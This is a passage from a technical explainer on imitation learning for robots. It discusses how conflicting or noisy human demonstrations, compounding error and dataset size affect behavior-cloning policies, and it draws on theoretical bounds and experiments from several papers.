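Zhang and colleagues tested outvoting on chess. They trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the written records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the board position. They trained one model only on players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength settings.

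At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, and much of that gain came from a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways.

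The 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players differ less in their errors, and they found that moves in common positions were less varied in the 1500 data. With only three models, this explanation is plausible but not established. They could measure variety only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle game.

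The most probable action is wrong when most demonstrators make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of them make the same error at one of the twenty choices. A policy that samples its actions still succeeds about 0.6% of the time, but a policy that takes the most probable action always fails.

Pauses above the peg cause a different failure. If a pause lasts 40 steps, "stay still" accounts for 40 of the 41 recorded actions in that state. A policy that takes the most probable action therefore never moves, while one that samples its actions starts to move after about two seconds on average, much as the operator did.

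With continuous actions, "most probable" means the highest probability density, which depends on how consistent the actions are as well as how common they are. Suppose 70% of the actions are correct but vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 30% are a mistake that people repeat with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two groups are far apart, the density peaks at about 0.56 for the correct actions and 1.20 for the mistake, so the mistake is the most probable action. This is likely to happen with idle commands in practice because they are almost identical every time.

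### Choices that belong together

The demonstrators in the twenty-decision example were bad at the task, but a policy can fail in the same way even when every demonstrator succeeds. Suppose 80% of demonstrators use strategy A for all twenty choices and 20% use strategy B. Both strategies work, but mixing them fails. If the state doesn't reveal which strategy is in progress, the recorded frequencies are again 80% and 20% at every choice. A policy that samples each choice separately sticks to one strategy with probability 0.8²⁰ + 0.2²⁰, which is again about 1.2%.

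In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) deliberately created such demonstrators to stop outsiders from copying a policy. Their agents moved around a grid of 100 squares and lost a point for each step until they reached a particular corner. The researchers trained two experts to reach the corner reasonably fast while making a clone of the pair as slow as possible. The experts averaged −16. A clone trained on a million of their steps scored −44, because it in effect chose between the two experts again in each square.

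A clone of two ordinary experts of similar skill scored −17, as well as the experts themselves. Disagreement between capable demonstrators can be disastrous, but in this simple world it had to be deliberately designed to have that effect. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues also found that a clone with a memory of its earlier steps performed almost as well as the experts it copied.

In robot tasks, the state often reveals the strategy soon after the robot commits to it. Once the gripper is well to the left of an obstacle, nearly all the recordings that pass through that position continue left. The danger is greatest at the fork, where the recordings go both ways. A policy that picks left or right at random there 20 times a second will typically be only four or five steps to one side after a second, whereas one that kept to its first choice would have moved 20.

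Action chunks reduce switching between strategies because the policy chooses less often. If each chunk covers five of the twenty choices, a policy trained on strategies A and B has to draw the same strategy only four times, and its success rate rises from 1.2% to 41%. A chunk that covers all twenty choices raises it to 100%. Conditioning the policy on its first choice also raises it to 100%, since everyone who began with A continued with A.

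Neither chunking nor history helps a sampling policy when the demonstrators' mistakes are independent. Demonstrators who are right 80% of the time get five choices in a row right only 33% of the time, so a policy that samples four such chunks gets all 20 choices right only 1.2% of the time, the same as if it sampled each choice separately. Remembering earlier choices doesn't help either, because they don't predict the next mistake. Chunking and history can make the policy stick to one strategy, but they don't identify which recorded actions were errors.

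### Mistakes the policy can undo

In many tasks, a wrong choice delays the policy but doesn't make the attempt fail. If the policy in the twenty-decision example could undo nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of an unrecoverable error at each choice would fall from 20% to 2%, and its success rate would rise to 67%.

The mistakes in robomimic's six-operator data were of this kind, at least for the people who made them. A policy can use the recorded recoveries only if its own errors lead to states that resemble those in the demonstrations.

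### What diffusion and flow policies change

According to *MARS Policy* (2026), flow policies can take several routes from the same state because they start from random noise. Such policies don't have to average conflicting actions, but Datres and colleagues show that they can still produce actions between two valid routes.

The reason is that the network's output changes continuously with the noise. In the obstacle example, if negative noise leads to −1 and positive noise to +1, the action must pass through the values in between as the noise crosses zero, and at those values the robot hits the obstacle. How often this happens depends on how abruptly the output changes. If the action equals the noise, clipped to the range −1 to +1, the robot hits the obstacle 38% of the time, as it does with a single Gaussian. If the action changes ten times as fast, the robot hits it 4% of the time.

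Datres and colleagues observed this in their navigation tasks. A flow policy succeeded in 100% of attempts with two routes and 99% with four. On the two tasks with 16 routes, it succeeded in 47% and 41% of attempts, although it found all or nearly all of the routes. Its output changed less abruptly on those two tasks, and many of its paths ran between valid ones.

Some policies, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, represent the choice of strategy with a hidden code. During training, a penalty with weight β limits how much information the code carries about the recorded action. To distinguish K equally common strategies without error, the code must carry at least log K nats, or 0.69 nats for two strategies. Datres and colleagues prove that this information can't exceed a constant divided by β, and they conclude that the default weight of 10 in Zhao and colleagues' policy is likely to leave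 it with a single strategy. A policy can still succeed with only one strategy. In the tissue task, a policy of a related type kept only one of the two approaches and succeeded 85% of the time.

On standard benchmarks, the ability to represent several routes seems to matter little. Datres and colleagues estimated that the demonstrations for five simulated benchmarks, including Push-T and Franka Kitchen, offer between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct options in a typical state. Pan and colleagues replaced each random choice of a flow policy with the average of 64 such choices, which should sharply lower success if the policy had learned separate routes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on Kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang.

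Pan and colleagues suggest that conflicts are rare because observations contain so many numbers that two recordings seldom pass through nearly the same state. A policy can then fit both recordings by switching sharply between their actions as the state changes, and a single-action policy can do this just as well as a flow policy can. In Kitchen, both kinds of policy completed the tasks in similarly varied orders.

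Conflict may still explain part of flow policies' advantage on precise tasks. Pan and colleagues recorded a new dataset with a trained policy that always took the same action in a given state, which removed any conflict. Flow's lead over single-action policies shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. But on Transport with six-operator data, where conflict should matter most, a simple two-step policy that always outputs the same action for a given state averaged 46%, compared with 40% for the flow policy.

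*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) likewise reports that trained policies often settle on one option in each state. In one example, four grasps were possible, but all ten samples from the policy were the same grasp. The paper attributes this to how engineers build datasets, combined with networks that nearly memorize them. Such a policy doesn't sample at the demonstrators' frequencies, so the twenty-decision argument doesn't apply to it directly. But if the recording it has memorized contains a mistake, it may repeat that mistake every time.

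A diffusion policy that learns both options can switch between them. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a driving policy that could produce both left and right turns in similar situations but was sometimes inconsistent in complex city driving when it had no route to follow. To address this, the paper adds a second output during training that predicts a single action, while the diffusion part still chooses the action on the road.

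A more expressive policy can also copy noise that a simpler one would have averaged away. *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the capacity of diffusion and flow policies makes them sensitive to jerks, pauses and jitter in human demonstrations, and that the resulting unsteady motion does the most harm in tasks that require precision. Their method steers the trained policy toward smoother action sequences during rollouts, without retraining, and raised success rates in simulation and on a real arm.

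## How one wrong action leads to others

A robot's action helps determine its next state, so a wrong action can put the robot in a situation where its policy is more likely to err again. Roboticists call this compounding error. It doesn't arise when a program labels photographs, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART* that in Pomerleau's early experiments, his vehicle would steer toward the edge of the road and then fail to recover.

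### How a small error grows

Suppose that in the Square task the policy commands a movement that is 2 millimeters off, so one finger comes down on the nut's handle instead of beside it. The nut turns and slides until it lies at an odd angle, half under the gripper. As Belkhale and colleagues point out, a small error in the action can cause a disproportionately large change in the state. Perhaps two of the 200 demonstrations contain a state like this one. Training lowered the loss only on recorded states, so here the network has to extrapolate. Its next command will probably be more than 2 millimeters off, which takes the robot to a state even less like the recordings.

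Belkhale and colleagues separate the policy's error in states that the demonstrators visit from its error in all other states. Successful training keeps the mismatch between policy and demonstrator below some small number β in the visited states, but nothing limits it elsewhere.

### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed the worst case in 2010, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Foster and colleagues restate the result for an episode that lasts H steps and earns a total reward of at most R. Let ε be the policy's average probability of choosing a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the states the demonstrator visits. Up to a constant factor,

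shortfall ≤ R · H · ε

where the shortfall is the demonstrator's expected reward minus the policy's. The chance of at least one wrong action in H steps is at most Hε, and the errors that follow can't cost more than R in total. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals H and the shortfall can grow as εH².

In a simple driving task, losses can grow roughly with the square of the episode length. A vehicle earns one point for every step it spends on the road, and the demonstrator never leaves the road. At each step on the road, the policy has a 0.001 probability of steering off, and it never returns because no recording shows how to get back. It loses an average of 4.9 points in a 100-step episode and 18.8 points in a 200-step episode, nearly four times as much. If someone put the vehicle back on the road after every mistake, the average losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

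Most robot tasks either succeed or fail, so R is 1 and the bound is proportional to H. At the same error rate, if every error were fatal, a policy would fail in 14% of 150-step episodes and 36% of 450-step episodes. An experienced operator takes roughly 150 steps to complete Square and 450 to complete Transport.

### Why early conflicts cost most

Belkhale and colleagues prove a bound that shows how the timing of errors matters. Let Mₜ be the average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's, in the states the policy reaches at step t. Their Theorem 4.1 then limits the distribution shift:

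D_KL(ρ_A, ρ_E) ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) · Mₜ, for t = 0 to H − 1

The weight H − t is the number of steps remaining, because a mismatch at step t can add to the shift at every later step. The states at step t + 1 depend on the states and actions at step t and on the physics of the environment. The physics is the same for the policy and the demonstrator, so the shift can increase by at most Mₜ from step t to step t + 1. In a 150-step episode, a mismatch at the start has a weight of 150, while an equal mismatch with ten steps left has a weight of 10.

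Suppose half the operators grip the nut by its handle and half by its far edge. If the policy mistakenly grips it between the two, the nut hangs at an unfamiliar angle for the rest of the attempt. If the operators disagree only about how to move the arm away once the nut is on the peg, this affects only the last few steps. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that measuring the spread of actions one step at a time misses the harm done by differing grips, because most of that harm comes later.

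The theorem bounds distribution shift, not task success. A slip just above the peg has a small weight because it comes late, but it can still ruin the attempt. BC training doesn't directly reduce the right-hand side, because Mₜ depends on the states the policy reaches, while training uses only the demonstrators' states. Mₜ is also a reverse KL divergence, which can be infinite, in which case the theorem sets no limit.

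### When the quadratic growth disappears

Foster and colleagues show that BC with the log loss can avoid quadratic growth. They assume a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state, and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies. (Similar results hold for infinite sets, with another measure of complexity.) The episode length H is no longer a separate factor. If a task either succeeds or fails, the bound doesn't depend on H, as long as longer episodes don't require more candidate policies. If each step earns a point, the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

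The older bound treats ε as fixed, but longer demonstrations can lower it. When one policy handles every step, a demonstration twice as long contains about twice as many examples of how to steer. In the driving task, if doubling the length to 200 steps also halves the error rate to 0.0005, the loss rises only from 4.9 points to 9.7. This argument fails if the learner trains a separate policy for each time step, because each policy still gets only one example per demonstration.

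The proof bounds the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choices at any point in an episode. This probability is the same in the states the expert visits as in those the policy visits, because the two runs are identical until the first departure. After that departure, the policy can lose at most R.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert did not increase with episode length. It did increase in a task where the network had to close a string of brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex policy. The experts were themselves neural networks, and the imitators had the same architecture so that they could represent the expert.

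Human demonstrations meet only some of these conditions:

- **One policy for all steps.** Robot policies normally satisfy this, since the same network chooses every action.
- **A deterministic expert.** Six operators with different habits are not deterministic as a group, and even one operator's hands shake. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for demonstrators who vary is weaker.
- **A set of policies that contains the expert.** This fails when people act on memories or information that the policy doesn't receive. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε₀ of cases, a term of R · H · ε₀ can return for BC that counts wrong predictions, and more demonstrations don't remove it.

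### Continuous actions

The bounds above depend on how often the policy takes exactly the expert's action, which makes sense for button presses but is a problem for continuous robot commands. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner estimating a curve from n exact points on it. The learner's average error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, yet in the worst case it almost never predicts a new value exactly, so a measure based on exact agreement would count nearly all its predictions as errors.

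They prove that the error can then grow exponentially with episode length, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the environment is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out. Their result applies to smooth, memoryless policies that output either a single action or an action plus the same kind of noise in every state. In the worst case, over an episode of H steps, such a policy's error during rollouts is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. For 150 steps, 1.05^H is about 1,500.

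A simplified version of the argument uses a single number x, the robot's deviation from the correct path. At each step the deviation becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is the policy's correction. The expert never deviates, so every recording contains only x = 0 and u = 0, which is consistent with both formulas. A correction that works under one formula makes the deviation grow faster under the other. With no correction, a deviation of 1 millimeter grows to about 12 centimeters in 50 steps. A single recording of the expert correcting a deviation would show which way to push. This toy system is unstable, but the full proof uses stable systems with the same ambiguity.

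When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of these stable systems, rollouts got worse during training while the held-out loss improved. Random actions did better than every trained policy. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary BC, and executing actions in chunks improved them further. But Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions and showed no growth in error, so exponential growth is only a worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary BC avoids this growth when the expert's states are spread out enough and the expert reliably corrects disturbances.

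*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks might help. While a chunk runs, the policy doesn't react to the state, so it can't amplify its own errors. If the robot is stable without the policy's reactions, those errors fade before the next chunk begins. The paper proves that with long enough chunks, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the episode. Robots that take position commands often have this stability, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm toward the commanded position. In tests on Tool Hang, the number of actions the robot executed before predicting again mattered much more than the number it had learned to predict.

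Two studies from 2026 complicate this explanation. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunks reduce compounding error, but they prove that a delayed policy, which chooses each action from an earlier state, achieves the same reduction. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal injected small action errors into twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether their effects grew or shrank. Few states showed clear shrinkage, and growth was common among states with a clear result. Letting the policy predict again after the error seldom turned growth into shrinkage. Fading errors therefore can't fully explain why chunks work.

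### Recoverability

How much damage a wrong action does depends on whether anyone can repair it. Recoverability measures the cost of one wrong action if the expert acts from then on. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then leaving every later action to the expert. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter as the largest possible loss from one action:

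μ = max over s and a of [ Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a) ]

If a wrong action does better than the expert's, it counts as zero loss. In Square, opening the gripper too early delays an expert by a few seconds, which hardly matters if enough time remains, but knocking the nut off the table makes the whole attempt fail. A task is recoverable when μ is small compared with R.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon designed DAgger, a method that uses recoverability. The partly trained policy controls the robot, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. In the classical analysis, this replaces R with μ in the bound on the shortfall. However, Laskey and colleagues note that people find this labeling tedious and that a partly trained policy can take a real robot into dangerous states.

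A low μ means that the expert can recover, but the trained policy may still be unable to. In the driving task, the expert might need only five steps to get back on the road. The policy stayed off the road for the rest of the episode because no demonstration showed a return. If it had learned from demonstrations that included returns and could also get back in five steps, it would lose about 0.5 points in 100 steps and 1.0 in 200, instead of 4.9 and 18.8. Flawless demonstrations can therefore lack the examples that the policy needs after its first mistake.

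### Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose

Laskey and colleagues' method, DART, collects examples of recovering from errors without letting the policy control the robot. While a person demonstrates, the computer adds random noise to the person's commands. The robot drifts off course, and the person steers it back. The robot executes the noisy command, but training uses the command the person intended.

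The noise should resemble the errors the policy will make, but engineers can't know those errors before training it. DART therefore trains a preliminary policy on a few ordinary demonstrations and measures how the policy's actions differ from the person's. It then matches the noise to those differences in size and direction, and scales the noise up if engineers expect larger errors during rollouts.

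Laskey and colleagues tested DART on a real robot that had to push aside boxes and bottles to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each of four people recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each of three conditions. A rollout succeeded if the robot identified the bottle and cleared a path to it; a separate planner handled the grasp. Policies trained without noise succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained with noise at three times the measured error variance. Doubling that noise lowered the success rate to 72%, perhaps because people found the disturbances hard to handle. DART's theory assumes that noise doesn't change how people act, which Laskey and colleagues concede may be false.

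Studies disagree about how carefully engineers must shape the noise. In Laskey and colleagues' simulations, fixed noise of equal strength in every direction did poorly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that such noise worked reliably, and in a simulated humanoid it did better than DART. They recommend also keeping some undisturbed demonstrations, because noise shifts the states away from the expert's usual path. They prove that training only on disturbed recordings can leave an error that more data will not remove.

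### Disturbed states and wrong actions

People also demonstrate recoveries by accident. In *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018) had one person demonstrate two tasks in a virtual environment with a mouse and keyboard. The person missed grasps, bumped into shelves, dropped objects and pushed them too far, then tried to correct each error. The researchers kept every attempt, including the failures. They trained one recurrent network on about 650 demonstrations of placing a box on a shelf and another on about 1,600 of pushing a box into position. Both datasets also included variations generated from the recordings.

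The trained policies corrected some of their own mistakes. For example, if the gripper passed the box without touching it, the pushing policy tried again closer to the box's center. On a real robot, which differed from the virtual one in gripper size and friction, the policies succeeded in 80% of placing attempts and 60% of pushing attempts. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues attribute the corrections to the imperfect demonstrations, but they didn't train a policy without those demonstrations for comparison. The imperfect demonstrations may also have taught the policies to miss more often.

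A DART disturbance can help the policy, but an accidental error teaches it a wrong action because the computer records the two differently. If noise pushes the gripper to the left, the recording contains an unusual state and the person's correct response, "move right." If the person moves left by mistake, the recording contains that response too, but first it contains "move left" as the action to imitate in an ordinary state. Belkhale and colleagues' simulations, which added noise to either the environment or the demonstrator's actions, are broadly consistent with this distinction.

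The driving task shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a careless driver steers off the road in 1% of steps and always returns within five steps. A policy trained on these recordings learns to return, but it also copies the driver's 1% error rate, which adds to its own 0.1%. The table gives the average points lost.

| Demonstrations | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawless driving, no returns | 4.9 | 18.8 |
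| Disturbed driving, intended actions recorded | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Careless driving, with returns | 5.2 | 10.4 |

In the longer episode, the careless driver's recordings produce a better policy than the flawless ones, because learning to return outweighs the extra mistakes. Deleting only the steps where the careless driver steers off would reduce the losses to those in the second row, while deleting every stretch that contains a mistake, including the return that follows, would result in the losses in the first row.

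## Why small datasets suffer more

One wrong action in a state does little harm if ten other recordings pass through the same state and show the right action. If no other recording comes near that state, the policy learns only the mistake. Small datasets have more states like this, so the same share of bad actions usually does more damage.

### The demonstrator gap and the learning gap

A policy can fall short because its demonstrators were poor or because it learned poorly from them. If J is the expected reward, the total shortfall is

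J(ideal) − J(policy) = [ J(ideal) − J(demonstrators) ] + [ J(demonstrators) − J(policy) ]

The first bracket is the demonstrator gap and the second is the learning gap. More recordings from the same people shrink only the learning gap. Foster and colleagues prove guarantees only for the learning gap, because they compare the policy with a demonstrator who may be far from ideal.

On Square, the two least skilled robomimic operators always got the nut onto the peg, but 13 of their 100 demonstrations ran past the benchmark's 25-second limit, so their success rate within the limit was 87%. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* reports that policies trained on all 100 demonstrations succeeded in 35% of rollouts within the same limit. The operators therefore fell 13 percentage points short of perfect success (the demonstrator gap), and the policies fell 52 points short of the operators (the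 learning gap).

The learning gap can also be negative, because a policy that always takes the most frequent recorded action can outperform its demonstrators. The margin depends on how much data the policy has.

### Counting visits

In the twenty-decision task, the demonstrators choose correctly 80% of the time at each decision, and one wrong choice by the policy ends the episode. A policy that samples actions at the frequencies recorded in the data completes about 1% of episodes, however large the dataset is. More data does help a policy that always takes the most frequent action, because that action is more likely to be correct in a larger sample.

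Suppose there is only one possible mistake at each decision, and the recordings visit each of the twenty states n times. With three visits, the policy errs in a state if at least two of the three recorded actions are mistakes:

3 × 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2³ = 0.104

It completes an episode if it is right in all twenty states, which has a probability of (1 − 0.104)²⁰, or about 11%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

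| Visits per state | Recorded actions that are right | States where the policy errs | Episodes completed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 80% | 10.4% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 5.8% | 30% |
| 11 | 80% | 1.2% | 79% |
| 25 | 80% | 0.04% | 99% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.7% | 86% |

In the last row, a good filter removes two of the five visits per state and raises the share of right actions from 80% to 95%. Success rises from 30% to 86%. Removing the same amount of data at random lowers success to 11%. The filter has to raise the share of right actions to a little over 85% just to keep success at 30%. A filter that reaches only 83% makes the policy worse, even though it removes a larger share of the mistakes than of the correct actions.

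With 25 visits per state, the unfiltered policy already completes 99% of episodes, so even a perfect filter can add less than one point.

All this assumes that correct actions outnumber mistakes. If 60% of the demonstrators make the same mistake at some decision, more data makes the policy worse there. Its chance of choosing correctly falls from 40% with one visit to 35% with three and 25% with eleven. This error is part of the demonstrator gap, and fixing it requires removing or correcting recordings rather than adding similar ones.

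Real robot states almost never repeat exactly, so a "visit" has to mean a recorded step with nearly the same state. Belkhale and colleagues counted how many such steps there are for a given step in the Square datasets. Their figures work out to an average of about 2.5 in the expert's 200 demonstrations, and between 3.4 and 4.3 in the 100 demonstrations from each of the better, okay and worse groups. These counts include the step itself and probably some of the moments just before and after it in the same recording. They also depend on how close two states had to be to count as a match. A network can generalize from more distant states, so it has somewhat more data to learn from than these counts suggest. Even so, these datasets resemble the upper rows of the table more than the row with 25 visits.

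### A bound for demonstrators who vary

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues' bound on the learning gap falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If the expert's actions vary, a slower term appears. With probability at least 1 − δ,

learning gap ≤ c₁ · √( σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + c₂ · R · log(n) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest possible total reward. Once the square-root term dominates, halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations instead of about twice as many.

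The quantity σ² measures how much the demonstrators' choices differ in value:

σ² = Σₜ average of [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]²

Q(s, a) is again the expected reward if the demonstrators choose every action after a, and V(s) is its average over the actions they choose in s. If half of them go left around an obstacle, half go right and both routes work, every action has the same value and σ² is zero. If they face a single decision, choose correctly 80% of the time and fail otherwise, V is 0.8 and σ² is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

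Foster and colleagues also prove that σ² can't exceed the variance of the demonstrators' total reward. If every demonstrator always succeeds and the reward counts only success, σ² is zero no matter how much their actions conflict. By this measure, robomimic's six operators were nearly ideal teachers when they had enough time, yet policies trained on their data performed worse than those trained on the expert's. This is consistent with the bound, because Π has to be large enough to include a policy that reproduces all the demonstrators' strategies, even if they are all equally good, and a larger Π raises the bound.

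Like the deterministic bound, this one assumes that the candidate policies include the demonstrators' own. When demonstrators vary, the network must therefore be able to match the probability with which they take each action, including mistakes, and a network that outputs a single action can't do this.

Better algorithms can't always avoid the slow term. For tasks that give a reward at every step, Foster and colleagues construct cases in which any learner has at least a one-in-eight chance of a gap proportional to √(σ²/n). This holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

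The bound only partly supports the claim that noise hurts small datasets most. The extra term due to σ² shrinks as n grows, but with very few demonstrations the 1/n term is larger, and it remains even when the expert never varies. A policy trained on five flawless demonstrations may therefore fail because it has too little data.

### Matching the demonstrator without the mistakes

People usually want a robot to do what the demonstrator meant to do. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how much data this takes. Their demonstrator follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, draws an action from a noise distribution instead. To match the good policy from recordings alone, a learner can need a number of demonstrations proportional to (1 − η)^−H, where H is the number of steps. With η at 0.2, that factor is about 87 for 20 steps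 and 7,500 for 40. The result holds even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution.

The twenty-decision task shows how such growth can arise. So far, an assistant has repaired the scene after every mistake, so each recording visits all twenty states. Without the assistant, a recording ends at the first mistake, and only 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%, of recordings reach the last decision. Getting eleven visits there takes about 760 demonstrations instead of eleven. Assuming equal visits to every state is therefore optimistic when a mistake ends the recording, but more reasonable when operators recover and finish the task, as robomimic's did.

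A learner that can ask the same error-prone demonstrator for actions in the states it reaches avoids the exponential growth. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds such a learner needs grows at most with the square of H. In their test, which involved adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with a demonstrator that erred 20% of the time, their interactive method did much better than BC.

### Why noise in the loss is not error in the policy

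Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, describe the effect of noisy demonstrations with squared error. Let μ(s) be the average recorded action in state s. With unlimited data, the loss of a policy that outputs one action splits into two terms:

L(π) = average of ‖π(s) − μ(s)‖² + average of Var(a | s)

The split works because deviations from μ(s) average to zero in each state, so the cross term vanishes. Kulkarni and colleagues call the variance term the noise floor, since no policy can lower it. Suppose a fraction α of the data comes from steady operators with variance σ_c² and the rest from shaky ones with variance σ_n². If both groups aim for the same action, the floor is

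σ̄² = α · σ_c² + (1 − α) · σ_n²

Removing the shaky operators lowers the floor but leaves less data. To describe this trade-off, Kulkarni and colleagues suppose that a filter keeps the best k demonstrations, each T steps long:

error(k) ≈ σ̄²(k) + C · d / (k · T)

Here d is the complexity of the policy class and C is a constant. As the filter removes more data, σ̄²(k) falls and the other term rises, so an intermediate k can be best.

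This formula misleadingly includes the noise floor in the policy's error. A policy that outputs exactly μ(s) has no error of its own, however widely the recorded actions scatter around μ(s). If the scatter comes from tremor, that policy does what the operators intended.

The noise harms the policy by making μ(s) harder to estimate. The average of m noisy measurements has a variance of σ²/m, and the corresponding textbook result for fitting a model with d parameters is

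policy error ≈ C · σ̄²(k) · d / (k · T)

In this version, filtering helps only if it reduces the variance by a larger factor than it reduces the data. Suppose half the recordings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half have 0.3. Removing the shaky half cuts the average variance from 0.05 to 0.01, a factor of five. Halving the data doubles the error, so overall the policy's error falls by a factor of 2.5. If the shaky half has a standard deviation of only 0.15, removing it raises the error by 23%.

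In general, removing all the shaky recordings helps only if their variance is more than 1 + 1/α times that of the steady ones, where α is the fraction of the data that is steady. The threshold is 3 when half the data is steady and 6 when a fifth is. But if the shaky operators also aim for a different action, they shift μ(s). More data doesn't correct that shift, so removing their recordings can help at any dataset size.

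The loss for a chunk of eight actions adds up eight errors, so its floor is eight times the floor for one action, but the floor per action stays the same. The higher total therefore doesn't support Kulkarni and colleagues' argument that policies that predict chunks of actions may be more sensitive to noise.

Their real-robot experiments illustrate the trade-off better than the formula. A diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of pushing a block succeeded in 68% of 25 rollouts. They then trained it on smaller subsets chosen either at random or for smooth motion.

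| Demonstrations kept | Random subsets | Smoothest demonstrations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 64% | 80% |
| 100 | 59% | 88% |
| 50 | 52% | 84% |

Random removal lowered the success rate at every size, while selection raised it. Policies trained on the three selected subsets succeeded in 20, 22 and 21 of 25 rollouts. Those differences are far too small to show which amount of filtering is best, although Kulkarni and colleagues say their results confirm that an intermediate amount is.

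A second task, picking up and placing an object, had only 80 demonstrations. Removing half of them at random lowered success from 76% to 55%, a 21-point loss, compared with 9 points when the block-pushing data was halved. Keeping the smoother half instead gave 76%, the same as training on all 80. The tasks differ in more than dataset size, but a filter plausibly has to make up for a larger loss on a small dataset before it improves on training with all the data.

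### Adding noise on purpose

The two formulas give different predictions about the effect of dataset size. If the noise floor were itself policy error, noisy actions would do as much harm in a large dataset as in a small one, but if noise does harm by making estimation less accurate, the harm should fade as data accumulates. Belkhale and colleagues ran experiments relevant to this question.

The experiments used scripts to solve two simulated tasks, with random noise added at every step. The tasks were Square and one in which a point moves across a plane toward a target without hitting an obstacle. In some datasets, the noise disturbed the movement itself and the intended action was recorded, much as in DART. In others, the noise was added to the script's action and the noisy action was recorded. The noise levels were matched so that both kinds of dataset covered the same range of states.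 For each setting, BC policies that output a single action were trained on three datasets, then tested under several levels of disturbance.

The table averages their success rates over the test conditions. For the obstacle task, it also averages over four noise levels in the data. For Square, it uses the one pair of noise levels they explicitly mark as comparable.

| Task | Demonstrations | Disturbed movement | Noisy recorded actions |
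|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle | 1,000 | 97% | 93% |
| Obstacle | 10 | 96% | 84% |
| Square | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Square | 50 | 59% | 47% |

On the obstacle task, cutting the data from 1,000 demonstrations to 10 lowered performance by about 1.5 points when the recorded actions were correct and by 9 points when they were noisy. On Square, the gap between correct and noisy actions grew from about 5 points to about 12 with less data. Belkhale and colleagues argue that a policy can't average out the noise from just a few examples. The results fit the estimation formula better than they fit a fixed floor.

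At lower noise levels on Square, however, more action noise improved results. When Belkhale and colleagues doubled the noise from 0.005 to 0.01, average success rose from 38% to 55% with 200 demonstrations and from 19% to 44% with 50. Noisy actions, like people's accidental errors, produce examples of recovery, and the smaller dataset gained more from this extra coverage. If the two kinds of noise are also matched at this lower level, noisy actions did better than disturbed movement with 50 demonstrations, at 44% against 29%. Action noise can therefore help or hurt, and both effects can be larger when data is scarce.

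Adding a fixed amount of movement noise to the data removed most of the harm that noisy actions caused on the obstacle task. With ten demonstrations, it raised average success from 84% to 97%.

Too much disturbance spreads a small dataset thin. In a simplified model, Belkhale and colleagues let q be the chance that one recorded next state lies close enough to the state the policy reaches. The chance that at least one of N recordings does so is

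1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 5%, the chance is 40% with ten recordings and 92% with fifty. Stronger disturbances lower q. On Square, policies trained on 200 demonstrations did best with a disturbance of 0.2 and much worse with 0.4. Filtering also lowers the chance by leaving fewer recordings, an effect that counting right and wrong actions doesn't measure. Removing a demonstration also removes its states, and in a small dataset there may be no other recording that comes near them.

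### When more human data does not help

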